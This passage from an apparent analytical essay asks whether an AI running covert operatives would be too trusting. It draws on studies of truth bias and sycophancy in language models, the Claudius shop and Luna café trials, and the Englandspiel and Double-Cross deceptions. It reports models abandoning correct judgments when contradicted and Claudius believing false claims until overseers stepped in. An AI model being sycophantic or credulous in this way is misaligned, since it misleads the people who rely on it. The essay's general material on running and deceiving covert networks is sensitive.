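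Developers could test for this bias much as they could for sunk costs, by giving two copies of the sponsor the same file on an operative. They would tell one copy that it had 20 other operatives and the other that it had none. The copies might sensibly choose different actions. But if the copy with no other operatives judged this one more likely to be genuine, its need for the operative would be influencing its belief.

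A working assumption can also turn into a belief without any wish behind it. Soter describes acceptance as a kind of gate, in which a person stops a belief from having its usual effects on their reasoning and actions. The person still has their doubts. But an AI sponsor that works for months would rely partly on its own notes. If it writes "road clear" because it had to assume so to act, a later copy may be unable to tell the assumption from a confirmed fact. It could reduce this danger by recording the probability and the reason beside each assumption, and by estimating the probability afresh when new reports arrive. The CIA's officers did something similar by voting repeatedly on Zhomov, which preserved their doubts even though they went on running him.

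An opponent can also create this dependence. The arrests that followed Ames's betrayal left the CIA short of Soviet sources and anxious to know why, and the KGB then offered it a source who claimed to know. Suppose an AI sponsor has ten operatives, each with a 10% chance of being false, and the opponent arrests 90% of the genuine ones and leaves its own people free. The sponsor would then have a greater need for each remaining operative, but the chance that any given one is false would have risen from 10% to about 53%.

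## Trust learned in training

An AI with plenty of operatives and no career or hopes at stake might still believe its operatives too readily, because it learned to in training. Language models learn from text by people, who mostly take each other at their word. Developers then train the models to be helpful to whoever is writing to them. Both steps could make a model too trusting without giving it a stake in any particular operative.

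### Why people believe each other

According to truth-default theory, which the communication researcher Timothy Levine developed, people assume that others are honest unless something makes them suspicious. The possibility of a lie usually does not occur to them, so they believe a statement without weighing it first.

One result is truth bias, the tendency to judge statements true more often than they are. Markowitz and Hancock (2024), in *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, had people and language models make nearly 1,000 judgments about whether statements were honest. The people called 59% to 64% of the statements true and were right 50% to 53% of the time, hardly better than chance.

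*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why people are so bad at detecting lies. Most signs of lying are only weakly related to lying, and people pay attention to body language, which is among the least informative signs. A handler who is confident that he can read faces may therefore be relying on weak evidence.

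Trust is still usually sensible. Most people are honest most of the time, and Markowitz points out in Higley (2025), *Can AI tell when someone's lying?*, that constantly doubting everyone would take a lot of effort and strain relationships. If 95% of what someone hears is true, they will be right 95% of the time by believing all of it. If they instead judged each statement separately, with the 53% accuracy of the best group above, they would be wrong nearly half the time.

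A handler is in a different position, because an opponent is trying to plant liars among the operatives and a single lie can do great damage. Where nearly all the operatives are lying, as they apparently were in Cuba, a handler who assumes they are honest will nearly always be mistaken.

### How a model could learn to trust

A language model first learns to predict text. If someone writes on a forum that their boiler has broken, most replies assume that it has. A model that predicts such replies well will tend to treat what it has just read as true. Markowitz and Hancock suspected that truth bias arises at this stage, but nobody has traced the mechanism inside a model.

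In the reinforcement learning that follows, the scores often come from people's ratings. Raters often prefer answers that agree with them, so the model can learn sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user at the expense of the truth. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) calls this a known side effect of training on human feedback. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its GPT-4o model after users complained that it endorsed obviously wrong claims.

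The problem persisted in later models. *The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning* tested models on mathematical problems that contradicted themselves, and GPT-5.2, on a high reasoning setting, behaved sycophantically on 36% of them. Such training made this behaviour more common. Training models to be warm can also make them less accurate and more sycophantic, according to work by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher cited in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026).

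Sycophancy and truth bias would mislead a sponsor in different ways. If an operative reported that a building was empty, a truth-biased sponsor would believe it, while a sycophantic one might doubt the report but give way when the operative insisted. Operatives would message an AI sponsor much as users do, so the model might try to please them even though they were supposed to be working for it.

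### Judging hotel reviews

In Markowitz and Hancock's experiments, the language models of the time called 67% to 99% of statements true, depending on the model and the question, which made them more trusting than people. GPT-4 also did not suspect deception unless someone asked it to judge honesty. This matters for a sponsor because operatives will not warn it that their reports might be false.

*Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Barkett, Long and Thakur, 2025) reports a larger test on newer models. The test used 200 hotel reviews, half genuine and half written by people who had made up their stay. Eight models judged each review three times, each time answering a differently worded question, for a total of 4,800 judgments. The first question asked only whether the writer was lying or telling the truth. The second raised the possibility of deception more directly, and the third stated that half the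 reviews were deceptive.

Half the reviews were genuine in every test. In the main comparison of six models, those that reason step by step before answering called 59.3% of the reviews true, against 71.0% for the others. But DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 called 78.7% true, while its non-reasoning V3 called only 55.3% true. The wording of the question could matter even more. A single sentence changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from too trusting to too suspicious. It called 66.5% of the reviews true when asked neutrally and 29% when the question mentioned deception.

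GPT-4.1 was the most trusting of the six. Averaged across the three questions, it recognised 98% of the genuine reviews but only 16% of the fakes. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 recognised about 74% of the genuine reviews and 65% of the fakes. Suppose a sponsor has 90 genuine operatives and 10 false ones, and the models judge operatives exactly as well as they judge hotel reviews.

| Judge | Genuine operatives believed, of 90 | False operatives caught, of 10 | Correct verdicts | Share of believed operatives who are false |
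|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who believes everyone | 90 | 0 | 90% | 10% |
| GPT-4.1 | 88 | 1.6 | 90% | 9% |
| o3 | 67 | 6.5 | 73% | 5% |

A developer who counted only correct verdicts would choose GPT-4.1, even though it misses more than 80% of false operatives and does no better overall than someone who believes everyone. But o3 would wrongly suspect 23 genuine operatives. GPT-4.1's rare accusations would also deserve more attention than o3's, because about 48% of them would be correct, compared with 22% of o3's.

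Models like GPT-4.1 recognise truths well and lies badly. Barkett and colleagues interpret this pattern as a form of sycophancy, but truth bias is a simpler description, because nobody had expressed an opinion for the models to agree with. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) had six of the same models judge 200 hotel reviews and then gave them a user's reply. The models changed 4% to 11% of their answers when asked whether they were sure, and 15.5% to 34% when told they were wrong.

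After the user contradicted their verdicts, every model became less accurate and more trusting, even though the user contradicted verdicts of "truthful" and "deceptive" alike. The share of reviews that o3 classified as true rose from 50.5% to 61.5%, and the share of fakes it detected fell from 73% to 55%. Jittham's figures for changed answers do not fit well with those for lost accuracy, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. An operative accused of lying will nearly always deny it, and a sponsor that behaved like these models would sometimes withdraw a correct accusation just because of the denial.

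### Accurate statements by dishonest people

Hotel reviews may make lie detection look easier than it is, because genuine and invented reviews can differ in style for reasons that have little to do with lying, and a model may pick up on those differences. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, designed a harder test. They asked people to argue for a statement and separately recorded whether each writer believed it. An argument counted as deceptive if its writer did not believe the statement, whether or not the statement was true.

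For example, one participant argued, without believing it, that camels store water in their humps and that it is a common misconception that the humps contain fat. Mistral-7B, a small model, detected no sign of deception and described the participant as correcting a mistake.

The usual verbal signs of lying were almost unrelated to whether an argument was deceptive, and every kind of model performed close to chance. When asked a simple question, the language models showed a truth bias, labelling most arguments honest. When the researchers told smaller models to reason step by step, this bias reversed. The score that looked best came largely from a model labelling everything deceptive. In the larger models, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, the truth bias returned whatever the prompt, and accuracy hardly improved. The pattern was similar in English and German.

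When Mistral wrongly trusted a writer, it often explained that the facts were accurate, the tone was honest or the writer was expressing a personal conviction. These are poor reasons to trust an operative, because build-up material is usually accurate too, and a practised double agent will sound sincere.

The setting can also make a model distrustful. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 studies in which Gemini 1.5 Flash judged recordings of people. It called 71.7% of statements about friends true, but when interviewers questioned people about cheating, it judged more than three-quarters of the interviewees to have cheated and lied about it. In one of the studies, Higley reports, it recognised 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truths. On interviews that people judge with over 70% accuracy, its accuracy fell to 15.9%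 when the proportion of liars was realistic. The same AI might therefore distrust an honest operative during an interrogation and believe a lying one in a friendly conversation.

### Lies that a model has rewritten

Operatives can use language models too. Pfründer and colleagues compared how well people and Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, could disguise lies. Both tried to fool a text classifier, a program trained to label personal stories as true or invented, which was right 78% of the time. Each attacker had to rewrite a story so that the classifier would give it the opposite label, without changing the story's meaning. They had up to ten attempts and saw the classifier's verdict and confidence after each one.

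Llama made invented stories pass as true 90.6% of the time, compared with 52.7% for people, and needed fewer attempts. But when the task was to make a true story look invented, people succeeded 52.2% of the time and Llama only 4.2%. People seem to have changed the particular features that suggest lying, while Llama made general changes that happened to suggest truth.

These results concern fooling a classifier, and do not show that Llama's versions would fool a person or a language model reading an operative's whole file. The attackers also saw the classifier's score, which a sponsor would be unlikely to share with an operative. But a sponsor that screened reports with such a classifier would have little protection from an operative who rewrote each report with a language model and could learn from the sponsor's reactions which versions it accepted. An honest operative might use the same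 model to fix spelling, so signs of rewriting would be weak evidence of deception.

### The gullible shopkeeper

Claudius, the Claude model that ran Anthropic's office shop, dealt with people who wanted things from it. During a vote to name its AI manager, an employee named Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague then told Claudius that their entire part of the company had voted for this name, and Claudius accepted the claim without evidence. When the colleague proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that Mihir had become chief executive. According to Anthropic, the people overseeing the project had to take back control.

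This was avoidable credulity, since Claudius could have asked a few of the supposed voters through the office messaging system.

Another employee said they had seen several people take goods without paying. Claudius asked which items were missing so that it could message the thieves, though it had no way to identify them. It then tried to hire the employee as a security officer at $10 an hour. The report may well have been true, but Claudius nearly gave someone a paid position of trust because of a claim it had not verified. An opponent would want a doubled operative to get such a position.

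Anthropic suspects that many of the shop's problems came from training the model to be helpful, which led it to make decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice". This training explains the discounts better than it explains the vote. A shopkeeper can give someone a discount without believing their story, but Claudius seems to have believed that the votes existed. Its trust in the colleague may have come as much from truth bias as from a wish to please.

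Anthropic later handed the shop to Wall Street Journal reporters so that people outside the company could try to trick Claudius. They found several ways to get free goods. OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials*, an AI-written summary of press reports, puts the losses across offices and newsrooms at over $1,000. The total does not separate the goods Claudius gave away because it believed a lie from those it gave away because somebody kept asking.

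### The employee who was late 17 times

Luna, the AI manager of Andon Market, also appears to have trusted an employee too much. The employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts before Luna recommended dismissal in August 2026. On one of those shifts, the employee was working alone and opened the shop 68 minutes late. TechFeed, summarising an article in The Decoder, says that Luna had written a staff handbook six days before hiring the employee. An employee was supposed to get a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days, and to be dismissed for further lateness.

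Luna lost track of the handbook. Eventually people at Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the employee was still suitable. The company said Luna "needed a nudge from us" to reach a decision (quoted in Pirate Wires, 2026).

Reports differ on whether the employee had received warnings. The Next Web says that Luna had issued increasingly serious warnings and arranged extra training over several months. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* also mentions a formal warning. But according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*, Luna had not noticed the pattern of lateness, and an Andon Labs staff member had to tell it about earlier warnings. Luna first recommended a formal warning and agreed to dismissal only after more prompting.

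These accounts can all be true if Luna gave the warnings and then forgot them. In that case its first recommendation was not especially lenient, because the handbook required a formal warning before dismissal, and a manager who knew of no earlier warning would have been right to start with one.

Forgetting only partly explains how Luna treated the employee. TechFeed says Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals and let the other 11 pass. If Luna knew about those 11, it was being lenient. Petersson, of Andon Labs, thought a human boss would probably have dismissed the employee much sooner.

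These accounts give little sign that the employee deceived Luna. None describes a false excuse or a forged timesheet, and Luna knew about at least some of the lateness, so the case is poor evidence that Luna was easily deceived. It is also a single event, as Andon Labs says in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), and the reports disagree on which Claude model was involved.

A sponsor can make the same decision out of false belief, forgetfulness or leniency, but developers could tell these apart by questioning it. Suppose the sponsor still pays an operative who has missed many meetings. If it says that the absences had innocent causes, despite evidence to the contrary in the file, it has a false belief. If it mentions the absences only after someone shows it the file, and then stops the payments, it had forgotten them. If it can describe both the absences and its own rule against them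 but pays anyway, it is being lenient.

An opponent could exploit any of these weaknesses, but forgetting would be especially useful because it makes a false operative look better over time. Suppose again that 10% of operatives are false, and that a false operative is 1.3 times as likely as a genuine one to miss any given meeting. Leaving aside the meetings the operative attends, 17 independent absences would raise the chance that the operative is false from 10% to about 91%. A sponsor with only six of those absences in its notes would put the chance at about 35%. It could reason perfectly from those notes and still be credulous, because it had failed to keep the other 11 absences that were available to it.

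### Hostile sponsors and stronger models

A fair objection is that these systems were assistants, while a covert AI sponsor would be a strategist with its own goals. Claudius was supposed to serve the people who were tricking it, and Anthropic had not trained it specially as a shopkeeper or added new defences against manipulation. An AI that regarded its operatives as tools might not care whether they liked it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet became suspicious of hotel reviews after one change of wording, so a model that decided for itself that people might be lying could presumably become suspicious too.

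This objection works better against sycophancy than against truth bias. A system that wants only results from its operatives has no reason to agree with them, but it could still have learned from human text to take reports at face value. The Abwehr's officers believed GARBO even though they were fighting a war against Britain. Training might also leave the system with agreeable habits that did not serve its new goals, and it would have to notice them before it could correct them.

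A sponsor also cannot work out whom to suspect just by being more suspicious. In the experiment with the camels, smaller models distrusted more of the writers, including honest ones, when they reasoned step by step. If the text of a report contains no sign of deception, a strategist cannot find one by looking harder.

Some evidence supports the argument that stronger models are less inclined to believe what they are told. The models that Markowitz and Hancock tested called up to 99% of statements true. By 2025, o3 called 49.5% of hotel reviews true when asked directly about deception, and it judged 74.5% of all the reviews correctly. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that reasoning generally reduces sycophancy, especially when a model's original answer was right. But reasoning sometimes hid the sycophancy behind a plausible argument instead of reducing it, and models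 were more likely to give in when a claim appealed to authority. An AI handler might therefore be more likely to believe a report if the operative attributed it to a general than to a driver.

Most of the models in the lie-detection experiments are also well behind those in use at the end of 2026. Newer ones may be considerably less trusting, particularly if developers train them to handle fraud. But improvement so far has been uneven, since R1 was more trusting than the simpler V3, and truth bias returned in the larger models that Velutharambath and colleagues tested. Greater ability should help most where a report contradicts itself or something else in the file, because a stronger model can remember and compare more details. It would help much less with a doubled operative whose reports were all accurate before the crucial false one.

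## No direct sight of the physical world

An AI sponsor that was not inclined to trust people would still have to find out whether its operatives had done what they reported. Suppose it pays someone to leave a package behind a petrol station in a town it knows only from maps. A human handler who doubted that the package was there could drive past and look, but an AI could only ask for another report.

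Reports are worth far more when they come from a source that neither the operative nor the opponent can influence, such as the defector Aspillaga. Few sources meet that standard completely, so the sponsor has to ask who could have falsified each report and what it adds to the operative's own account.

### Evidence of a distant task

| Source | Who could falsify it | What it adds to the operative's word |
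|---|---|---|
| Another message from the operative | The operative, or whoever controls them | Almost nothing |
| A photograph the operative sends | The same people | Little, unless it shows a detail they could not have invented |
| A receipt | The operative or a friendly shopkeeper | Some evidence of a purchase, but not of what happened to the goods |
| A fixed camera | Whoever installed it or runs its network | A lot, if the operative and the opponent did neither |
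| A public record | The officials who keep it | A lot against a fabricator, little against a state |
| A news report | The publisher, the authorities or someone who staged the event | Something, if the reporter did not rely on the operative |
| A satellite image | The company that sells it, or someone who arranges the scene below | Evidence of a new building, but not of a hidden package |

Photographs are weaker evidence than they used to be. *A DoorDash Driver Was Fired for Using AI to Fake Food Delivery* (Small, 2026) describes a driver in Austin, Texas, who accepted an order, immediately marked it as delivered and sent an AI-generated picture of the food at the customer's front door, though no food had come. The customer, Byrne Hobart, posted the picture online beside a photograph of his real door, which looked nothing like it, and DoorDash banned the driver. Hobart admitted that his story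 would be easy to fake. But *DoorDash confirms driver used AI image to fake delivery* (ARY News, 2026) adds that another Austin customer reported the same trick by a driver with the same display name.

The driver failed because the person at the real door wanted the food and had no reason to protect the driver. Some AI managers have people like this around them. *The barista is human* (Brooks, 2026) describes a café in Stockholm that an AI called Mona manages for Andon Labs, where customers can pick up a telephone and ask Mona questions. A customer could therefore tell Mona that the café had no sandwiches, even if the baristas said otherwise. When the job is a package behind a petrol station, there is no customer to report a problem, or the only customer is another operative.

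The sponsor's own payment records may not help either, because they can show that the sponsor believed a task was done without showing that anyone did it. The Associated Press (2025) reported that a former driver had pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal more than $2.5 million from DoorDash by getting it to pay for deliveries that never happened.

A manager that cannot see its premises can also make mistakes when nobody lies to it. Mona ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for the tiny café. Andon Labs thinks Mona had forgotten its earlier orders. A human manager who had forgotten them would still have seen the boxes.

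### The Englandspiel

The closest human precedent for a sponsor in this position is Britain's Special Operations Executive (SOE) during the Englandspiel, or "England game", of the Second World War. Britain set up SOE in 1940 to stir up resistance in occupied Europe. SOE knew its operatives in the Netherlands mainly through their radio messages, and from March 1942 German counterintelligence wrote most of those messages.

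TracesOfWar's *England game* tells the story in detail. In November 1941 SOE parachuted in a radio operator, Huub Lauwers, and a saboteur, Thijs Taconis. It knew so little about conditions in the country that it gave them silver coins which were no longer valid. Taconis came to trust an informer for Hermann Giskes of the Abwehr who was posing as a resistance member. On 6 March 1942 the Germans arrested Lauwers, who was carrying three unsent coded messages.

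SOE had prepared for this by giving operators a security check, a deliberate error that marked their genuine messages. A captured operator could agree to transmit for the enemy as long as he left out the check. Lauwers's check was to make an error in the 16th letter of a message, or in a later letter whose position was a multiple of 16. He told the Germans that his check was to misspell the word "stop". On 19 March he sent the first message under German direction, without the real check.

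MI6, Britain's older foreign intelligence service, received SOE's radio traffic at the time and reported that the check was missing. Lauwers had included it correctly in all 17 messages he sent before his capture. But Charles Blizard, who ran SOE's Dutch section, blamed poor equipment, nerves, forgetfulness or atmospheric interference. He only briefly postponed the arrival of another operative, Nol Baatsen, who parachuted down on the night of 27 March to a reception party that included Giskes's informer.

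Blizard's explanation was reasonable for one message, because the operators had weak transmitters and many messages reached London garbled. But SOE investigated each missing check separately and never looked at the whole series. Suppose bad conditions spoiled the check in one genuine message out of five. One spoiled check would mean little, but five in a row would happen only about once in 3,000 times (0.2⁵), unless a single lasting fault caused them all.

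SOE judged messages mainly by their content, and Giskes made sure the content seemed reliable. London even helped him by reminding a second captured operator, Han Jordaan, to include his check after he had left it out. Jordaan then had little choice but to give the Germans the real check. Lauwers later said he had also worked the word "caught" into his transmissions. Nobody can confirm this, because the British burned the telegrams after the war.

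London announced new arrivals by radio and relied on its radio contacts to meet them, so the parachutists landed among Germans and their Dutch helpers. The parachutists' radios and codes gave Giskes new channels, and he had 12 by the end of October 1942. London also told its separate groups to contact one another, which let one arrest lead to the next. The Germans eventually controlled 18 transmitters, according to *Mission not accomplished* (Judd, 2002), a review of M. R. D. Foot's official history.

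A network that never achieved anything would have looked suspicious, so Giskes arranged what Time's *Operation North Pole* calls "results" for London to learn about from other sources. In August 1942 German troops fired blanks for a few minutes near a radio station at Kootwijk that communicated with U-boats. Giskes used Lauwers's radio to report that an attack had failed in a minefield, and the next day Dutch newspapers reported that the defenders had driven off an attack. London decorated Taconis, who was in prison, for courage. A year later two of Giskes's men blew up an old barge full of scrapped aircraft in Rotterdam and reported it as a valuable German ship. Giskes also let some British airmen escape through Spain.

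London did try to meet its operatives. It repeatedly ordered George Jambroes, the supposed leader of a secret army, to return and report. Giskes, who was holding Jambroes prisoner, first replied that Jambroes was indispensable and then that he had died in a gunfight. London appointed Karel Beukema to succeed him, but Beukema was also a prisoner, and Giskes invented a death for him too. Watt (1998) says in *Blunders behind enemy lines* that every operative London pressed to come home had an unfortunate accident.

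By the end of May 1943 Colonel Mattheus de Bruijne, SOE's Dutch partner in London, had become suspicious because nobody ever returned, and he refused to supply more people. Weapons drops continued until the Royal Air Force stopped them. It had lost 12 aircraft and 83 men, a loss rate of more than 10% on flights where 1% to 3% was normal.

At the end of August two prisoners, Pieter Dourlein and Ben Ubbink, escaped through a window above their cell door. Giskes promptly told London that the two had changed sides and were on their way to spy for Germany. They reached Switzerland in November and reported that the Germans controlled the whole organisation. De Bruijne believed them, but his British colleague did not. When they arrived in London in February 1944, SOE arrested them and held them until mid-June.

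The British had meanwhile begun to send messages so dull that Giskes realised they knew about the deception. In April he sent a mocking, unencrypted farewell, promising future visitors the same care as before. In 1953 the Foreign Secretary accepted as substantially correct that the Germans had captured 54 operatives and executed 47 of them (Hansard, 1953). The historian Loe de Jong put the total at 130 dead and more than 200 imprisoned, because the deception also let the Germans infiltrate the Dutch resistance.

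### Distance or bad judgement

Distance explains part of this disaster. The British could land small aircraft secretly in France but not in the Netherlands, and the Germans guarded the Dutch coast. Until 1943, the little news that reached London from the Netherlands was often more than a month old. SOE therefore could not send an officer over for a short visit, or bring Jambroes back for questioning. The newspaper stories and escaped airmen that seemed to support its operatives' reports had all come from places where Giskes could arrange events.

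But MI6 was just as far away. When the Germans captured one of its operators and had him transmit, he left out his check and MI6 broke off contact. MI6 also broke off contact in October 1942, when the Germans tried to use the radio of another captured man, Peter Niermeyer. Distance therefore cannot explain why SOE ignored the missing checks.

Bias may explain it, though probably not alone. Judd blames a human desire to believe anything but the worst case, along with poor training, ignorance of Dutch conditions and pressure for results. Van der Mandele suggests that psychologists would call this "tunnel vision", a reluctance to consider alternatives to a preferred line of thought, but notes that other sections missed such signs too. Some of the trouble came from careless clerical work, as SOE's decoders often decoded only the part of a message that mattered to them and skipped the letters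 that contained the check.

An AI sponsor could easily have avoided that mistake. It could have checked every message for the agreed error and counted the omissions without growing bored. If it had then acted on them as MI6 did, it would have closed Lauwers's channel in March 1942, before Baatsen jumped.

It would not have detected every captured radio. Jo Buizer gave the Germans his real security check after his arrest in June 1942. Ubbink gave up his after five days in prison, because the Germans knew so much that he thought London had betrayed everything. Messages in the right code with the right check would have satisfied MI6 too. To discover those captures, London needed someone to check in person whether the operatives were still free.

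### The value of a meeting

Thomas Mulligan, a researcher at the RAND Corporation and a former CIA handler, expects meetings in person to become more important. His *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026) gives the example of a friend who asks for money. A request made face to face is genuine, but one made by email, telephone or video is more likely to be a scam, because AI can now imitate a person's voice and appearance. Mulligan concludes that people should trust digital messages less by default, and that spies should keep using old methods such as the dead drop, through which a handler can be sure that the material came from the operative.

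Mulligan also argues that as AI makes messages more persuasive, a rational receiver should give them less weight, because the receiver cannot cleanly separate the evidence in a message from the attempt to persuade. Mulligan thinks this may justify less trust in anything people do not say in person.

The argument about identity is stronger. London was corresponding with Germans who used the names of men in prison, and one meeting with Jambroes while he was free would have told it a great deal. But as Mulligan acknowledges, a message that really comes from the operative can still be a lie. Zhomov deceived the CIA's Moscow chief even though they met in person and Zhomov really was a KGB officer, as he said. The argument about persuasion is weaker because a charming liar can also be persuasive in person, perhaps more so than in writing.

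A meeting also lets a handler ask an unexpected question and hear the answer before anyone can draft it. An AI sponsor could try this over a video call, but it would not know who was standing behind the camera, and the face on the screen might be fake.

A human service that doubts an operative can send an officer it has employed for years to check on them. An AI sponsor without such staff would have to hire another operative it had never met. It could hire a third person to check on the second, but then it would have to trust the third.

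Fabricators have also become harder to recognise at a distance. Mulligan says that until recently, a false source who produced convincing photographs or documents had help from an intelligence service. Now an operative can give a language model some names, an organisation chart and their own past reports, and ask for a plausible new report. Image generators can supply the pictures. An AI sponsor that learned from old cases might take a rich file of documents as proof that the operative was either genuine or backed by a state, when one person with a laptop had made it.

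### What human handlers actually see

The comparison with human handlers can exaggerate the AI's disadvantage, because handlers rarely witness the events their operatives report. A handler who meets an official in a park sees the official but not the ministry, and staff at headquarters usually see neither. SOE's officers ran the Dutch network from an office in London, much as an AI sponsor would have to work from a distance.

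Meetings can also mislead. In August 1943 Giskes sent London a sergeant named Knoppers, who believed he was travelling for the resistance but carried reports the Germans had written. He could tell the British nothing useful, yet Seymour Bingham, who had replaced Blizard, took his arrival as confirmation that all was well. Knoppers was honest, so sharper questioning would not have caught him in a lie. Six months later, Dourlein and Ubbink told the British the truth in person and were imprisoned. They contradicted themselves on some details, as tired people do, and Giskes had already discredited them in a message to London.

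Direct observation does not always help either. In September 1943 Bingham had an operative, Cnoops, parachute into northern France without telling anyone in the network. Cnoops spent several weeks in the Netherlands and still could not tell clearly what was happening.

Even eyewitnesses can disagree about simple facts. CIA's *North Pole Documents* (1964) compares how Giskes and his police colleague Joseph Schreieder describe the night of Baatsen's arrival in their memoirs. Giskes recalls a small crescent moon and clouds with only a few stars showing through. Schreieder recalls a clear sky and a moon bright enough to drive by without headlights. Astronomy provides an independent check, since nobody could influence the moon. It was less than five days from full, so Giskes's crescent is wrong.

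An AI sponsor could run many more checks of this kind than a handler has time for. Mulligan notes that anyone can now order commercial satellite images that show details about 30 centimetres across, and suggests that drones under AI control could cheaply watch whether operatives work where they claim and meet the people they say they meet. Mulligan also cites a system that analysed faces to tell liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy in a laboratory, though it would surely do worse in the field. Drones would come closest to letting an AI see for itself, but somebody would still have to launch and recharge them, and that person could deceive the AI.

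### When more records help

People in London already had much of the evidence they needed, but each had only part of it. MI6 knew about the missing checks, the air force knew its losses, and de Bruijne knew that nobody had come home. But de Bruijne received only summaries of the telegrams, without the checks. Leo Marks, SOE's young head of codes, had noticed that the Dutch operators were the only ones in occupied Europe who never made a mistake in transmission, which was hard to believe when they were frightened and working in attics. According to Watt, Marks argued for two years that the Germans controlled the network, but his superiors ignored him.

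Personal feuds made it harder to put the evidence together. Braat (2018), in *Loyalty and Secret Intelligence*, argues that cooperation between the British and Dutch services depended more on personal loyalties than on formal procedures. The first head of SOE's Dutch section thought the Dutch intelligence chief François van 't Sant unreliable and refused to work with him. An AI sponsor that received all these records could compare them in minutes and would have no such feuds.

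Such a comparison can succeed even when the opponent could have falsified every record, because the opponent has to get every detail right, including details it does not know the sponsor is measuring. Giskes wrote the messages, but he apparently did not think to add the mistakes a real operator would make. Comparisons like this may be the AI's best way to compensate for not seeing the physical world. The advantage shrinks when the opponent can also use AI, which could add realistic mistakes if someone thought to ask for them.

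More records help much less when they all depend on the same person. Suppose a sponsor thinks there is a 50% chance that an operative left the package behind the petrol station. The operative sends 20 photographs, a receipt and a record of the phone's location. An operative who did the job would certainly send these, and one who did not would fake them 60% of the time. These records therefore raise the chance that the package is there to about 63%. Another 20 photographs would add nothing, because an operative who could fake the first 20 could fake those too.

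The sponsor could also pay a passer-by to look. Mulligan suggests that a security service's AI could offer people nearby a small fee to take a photograph or inspect a piece of rubbish. If the passer-by has no connection to the operative and is right 90% of the time, a "yes" raises the chance from 63% to about 94%, which is more than any number of extra photographs from the operative could do.

If there is a 50% chance that the opponent controls the passer-by and would have them say yes regardless, the same answer raises the chance only to about 74%. The sponsor can make this control less likely by choosing the passer-by at the last minute from a large crowd and not explaining what the picture is for. But if it always hires through the same website, the opponent's people can sign up there and wait to be hired.

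## Information that authorities can shape

When one operative lies, the sponsor may still learn the truth from other sources. But an opponent who governs the country may also control those sources, including the other operatives, police statements and some newspapers. An AI sponsor would be vulnerable in another way, because other people chose its training text and run the search engines it uses.

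Suppose four operatives in the same country all report that a bridge is still standing, and the sponsor thinks there is a 10% chance that the opponent controls each of them. If the opponent had to catch each one separately, the chance that it controls all four is 1 in 10,000 (0.1⁴). But if all four landed at the same port, and there is a 10% chance that the opponent catches everyone who lands there, the chance is 10%, even though the four reports would look the same.

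### How Britain ran Germany's network

Germany was in the second position for much of the Second World War. Masterman claims that Britain actively ran the German espionage system in Britain from the fall of France in 1940 until British armies returned to France in 1944. Geography helped the British control what Germany could learn. Early in 1940 a German could still visit England to negotiate the sale of a patent bandage, but after June legitimate travellers from the Continent had to come through Sweden or Portugal, and the British could watch so few routes without much difficulty.

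Early double agents helped the British find later German operatives. According to HistoryNet, a double agent called SNOW was in radio contact with the Abwehr's Hamburg station, and from this the British learned the frequencies, hours and message headings the Germans used. Codebreakers could then pick out the Abwehr's other traffic, and by April 1940 they were beginning to read it. During 1941 the British regularly found out from decrypted messages that new operatives were on their way. The National WWII Museum's *Secret Agents, Secret Armies* also credits codebreaking for the early captures. Some newcomers carried the name of an emergency contact, who was almost always someone the British already controlled.

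From January 1941 to May 1945, officials met every week as the Twenty Committee, named after the Roman numeral XX, which is also a double cross. They decided which true facts the double agents could give away, and compared the agents' stories. If two agents contradicted each other on something easy to check, the Germans might distrust both, but reports that were too alike would also look suspicious. So the stories had to match about as loosely as honest witnesses' accounts do.

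The Germans had sources besides the double agents. Masterman lists aerial photographs, intercepted radio messages, prisoners, neutral embassies, and older knowledge that they could check against the British press. Before the Normandy landings, the British therefore backed up the double agents' reports of imaginary army units with dummy landing craft and false radio traffic. A German map of British forces dated 15 May 1944, which the Allies later captured in Italy, showed how completely the Germans had accepted the imaginary army. A booklet for German field commanders had coloured drawings of its divisional badges.

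The British could also often find out whether a story had worked by reading decrypted German messages, whereas Begoum's officers had to judge a sponsor's trust from the way it treated an operative. The Eisenhower Foundation (2025) describes the decrypts as a constant check on how far the Germans believed the double agents. In January 1944, for example, secret sources showed that the British had been wrong to fear that the Germans distrusted the double agent BRUTUS, and officials then approved him for the Normandy deception. Authorities who could read an AI sponsor's private notes or messages could learn in the same way whether it believed their stories.

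### Real places and real times

The double-cross system could deceive the Germans even with details that were individually true. In September 1944 Germany began firing rockets at London, and it depended mainly on reports from Britain to correct its aim. The Germans could calculate when each rocket should have landed, so they could identify a rocket from the time of its explosion. The double agents reported real places that rockets had hit, chosen so that the average fell in central London, but paired them with the times of other rockets that had landed five to eight miles short. The Germans would conclude that the settings for those short shots were correct.

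Between 20 January and 17 February 1945, the real average point of impact moved east by about two miles a week, ending well outside the London region. A captured German map, based on two weeks of reports, placed it near Charing Cross, in central London.

Only the pairing of place and time was false, so anyone who checked a report against a photograph would have found the damage it described. An AI sponsor could have calculated the correction faster than the Germans did, but it would have made the same error.

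Luck sometimes helped as well. In 1945 the double agent TATE reported minefields that did not exist, supposedly after entertaining a talkative friend from a minelaying ship. A U-boat's crew then radioed, without giving their exact position, that a mine had damaged the boat so badly that they had to scuttle it. The Germans assumed that it had hit one of the mines TATE had reported, and closed 3,600 square miles of sea to their submarines.

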